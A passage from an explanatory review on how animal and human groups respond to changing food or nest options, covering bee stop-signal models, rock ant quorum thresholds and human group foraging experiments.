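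An inspector doesn't have to wait for news or persuasion from other bees, so the only delay is the time until her next visit. When there are many inspectors, the first visit comes soon. If 20 retired foragers each checked a feeder once an hour, at random times, one would arrive every three minutes on average. Inspectors play the same role as the explorers in Kim, Kilpatrick and Josić's model, since most of their trips bring back nothing. Of the bees in these experiments, inspectors come closest to acting alone, but they still belonged to a colony, so they can't stand in for truly solitary bees.

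The dance response is slower partly because of adoption delay. *Honey bees use social information in waggle dances more fully* (2012) reports that unemployed foragers who had followed a dance for an unfamiliar source more often went back to their familiar one, especially when it was close. These bees had the new information but did not act on it, probably for good reason, since checking a nearby source takes little effort.

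### When bees stop one another

Bees can also discourage nestmates. A bee that has met danger or crowding at a feeder may butt or vibrate against a dancer to make her stop, which biologists call a stop signal. Bidari and colleagues modelled how such interactions affect a colony whose two feeders, A and B, keep swapping quality. If u_A and u_B are the shares of bees committed to each feeder, then

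du_A/dt = (1 − u_A − u_B)(α_A + βu_A) − γu_A − S.

Uncommitted bees find feeder A on their own at a rate α_A, which equals its quality, or follow recruiters to it at a rate βu_A. Committed bees abandon the feeder at a rate γ, and other bees make them stop or switch at a rate S. The equation for feeder B has the same form.

In the model, recruitment can prolong an outdated choice even when there is only one feeder. If the food runs out and bees don't inhibit one another, α_A and S are zero. All the bees then eventually leave the feeder only if the abandonment rate γ is larger than the recruitment rate β. With β = 2 and γ = 1, half the colony goes on visiting the empty feeder indefinitely, because recruits replace the bees that give up. Real bees are less likely to make this mistake because they dance less as their source gets worse, whereas the model keeps β constant.

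Bidari and colleagues compared four kinds of inhibition between bees, each with its other rates tuned to bring in as much food as possible:

- Under direct switching, a bee from the better feeder converts a bee from the worse one to her own choice.
- Under discriminate stop signalling, when bees from different feeders meet, one of them stops foraging.
- Under indiscriminate stop signalling, one of any two foragers that meet stops, whichever feeders they use.
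- Under self-inhibition, one of two bees from the same feeder stops.

Direct switching brought in the most food in most environments, because converted bees go straight to the better feeder without an idle period. Self-inhibition did slightly better when the feeders swapped very quickly. Strong discriminate stop signalling could keep the colony stuck on the old feeder, because the many bees there inhibited the few from the new one. Cross-inhibition caused the same problem in Talamali and colleagues' robots. Inhibition therefore keeps a colony adaptable only if it acts mainly on the supporters of the worse option.

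Direct switching has an advantage here because that condition is built into it. Bees would have to know which feeder is better, but real foragers apparently don't compare sources. Observers have seen scouts change their dance from one nest site to another, but Bidari and colleagues acknowledge that this seems rare. Their result is a prediction about what would help bees and still needs testing on real colonies.

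The model also gives a direct measure of what a slow response costs. Suppose the worse feeder has half the quality ᾱ of the better one and a trip there only just pays for itself. If a share ū of the colony ends up at the better feeder, and the colony approaches that share at a rate λ, the average yield when the feeders swap every T minutes is about

J = (ᾱ/2)·[ū + (1 − 2ū)(1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)].

In this example, ᾱ = 2. One colony eventually gets 90 percent of its bees to the better feeder, at a rate of 0.1 per minute, and another gets only 70 percent there, but at a rate of 1 per minute. If the feeders swap every 100 minutes, the slower colony collects more, 0.82 compared with 0.70. If they swap every 30 minutes, the faster colony collects more, 0.69 compared with 0.65. The two collect the same amount when the feeders swap about every 37 minutes. The delay in both colonies is all adoption delay,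 because the two-feeder equations leave out the time bees spend travelling with news.

### Ants that need a home quickly

A colony can also shorten its adoption delay by requiring less agreement. The rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis* chooses a new nest by quorum. In 2003, Nigel Franks and colleagues reported that colonies used a lower quorum in harsh conditions than in mild ones. In harsh conditions they chose faster but were worse at picking the better nest. The errors came from spending less time judging the nests, not from missing news, because the colonies had discovered all the nests before they started to move.

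A lower quorum lets a colony decide sooner but makes it more likely to choose a poor nest. Suppose a good nest gains a supporter every two minutes on average and a poor nest gains one every four minutes, independently and at random times. With a quorum of five, the colony decides after about nine minutes and picks the poor nest 14 percent of the time. With a quorum of one, it decides after just over a minute but picks the poor nest 33 percent of the time. The lower quorum is worthwhile if eight more minutes in the open would harm the colony more than the extra risk of choosing the poor nest.

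A quorum of one amounts to letting a single ant decide, so this kind of experiment comes close to comparing group and individual decisions. But Franks and colleagues did not test isolated ants, and the nests stayed the same during each choice. Their experiment shows that ants can adjust how fast they decide, but it does not show how readily they would reverse a decision.

Colonies can avoid part of the trade-off by preparing. Stroeymeyt, Giurfa and Franks (2010), in *Improving Decision Speed, Accuracy and Group Cohesion through Early Information Gathering*, argue that rock ants can decide faster, more accurately and with less splitting of the group if they learn about possible nests before they have to move. Advance work also saved time for the teams of language models with preassigned tasks, but it helps only if the options haven't changed by the time the group needs them.

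### People chasing food on a screen

In *Group Foraging in Dynamic Environments* (2012), Roberts, Cheesman and McMullen gave people outdated information about one another. Twelve groups of 7 to 12 students moved icons around a virtual world to collect food, which appeared in two pools. One pool received 70 percent of new food and the other 30 percent. At some point between 162 and 210 seconds into each five-minute game, the pools swapped shares without warning.

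In some games, the colour of each player's icon showed how much food that player had collected in the previous 30-second block. The colours updated only at the end of each block, so the information was on average half a minute old. The researchers expected this delay to hold groups back, because players at the formerly rich pool would still look successful after the change.

The researchers measured the average share of foragers in the initially rich pool over the 78 seconds before the swap, and subtracted the average share over the 78 seconds after it. A group that divided itself in exact proportion to the food, and moved as soon as the food was swapped, would score 0.40.

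| What players could see | Food visible | Food hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No other players | 0.302 | 0.031 |
| Other players, no success colours | 0.239 | 0.071 |
| Other players and success colours | 0.205 | 0.054 |

Scores depended by far the most on whether players could see the food. They were slightly lower with success colours than without, as the researchers predicted, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. With only 12 groups, the experiment can't rule out a modest slowing. But it does suggest that people don't automatically follow late information, especially when they can see the food themselves.

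The 30-second lag was a transmission delay, the only one researchers imposed in the experiments in this section. The scores measure the whole response lag, including a part that had nothing to do with other people. Uneaten food stayed in the old pool after the swap, which gave players a reason to remain.

Players who could not see anyone else are the closest comparison to people acting alone, although they still competed for the same food. They responded the most of any group when the food was visible and the least when it was hidden, which suggests that watching others helped players notice the change when they couldn't see the food. Neither difference was conclusive, but the pattern makes sense because other people's movements are most useful to someone who can't see the food.

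### When copying pays the individual

Deffner, Mezey and colleagues (2024), in *Collective incentives reduce over-exploitation of social information in unconstrained human groups*, studied a more gradual change, in which people used up a resource as they collected it. Forty groups of four searched a three-dimensional virtual world for hidden patches of coins. Players could see when someone else was digging and could join in. Some rounds had five rich patches, and others had 15 poorer ones. In half the groups, the researchers paid players according to their own success, and in the other half according to the group's.

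When there were only a few rich patches, players who often joined others' discoveries collected more coins, but groups did better when fewer players shared a patch. Players paid individually collected about eight fewer coins in these rounds than in rounds with many poor patches. Players paid as a group did equally well in both, were less inclined to approach successful teammates, and became more selective over time. Group payment therefore reduced a conflict that also appears in Torney and colleagues' model, where copying helps the individual at the group's expense.

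Players here got news almost instantly because they could see each other digging. The delay came from walking to the patch, and the coins could be gone by the time a player arrived. A player could therefore respond immediately to accurate information and still arrive too late. Better communication or a greater willingness to change course would not prevent this, but choosing only nearby patches might.

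Deffner and colleagues also tested people searching alone, who collected more coins on average than members of groups did. The solitary players had no competitors, so this difference doesn't show that coordination made people worse at searching. A fairer comparison would have four isolated players compete for the same patches without seeing one another. In Abofol and colleagues' two-button experiment, where nobody's choice used up a reward, groups did worse than individuals after the change only when the researchers paid members to agree.
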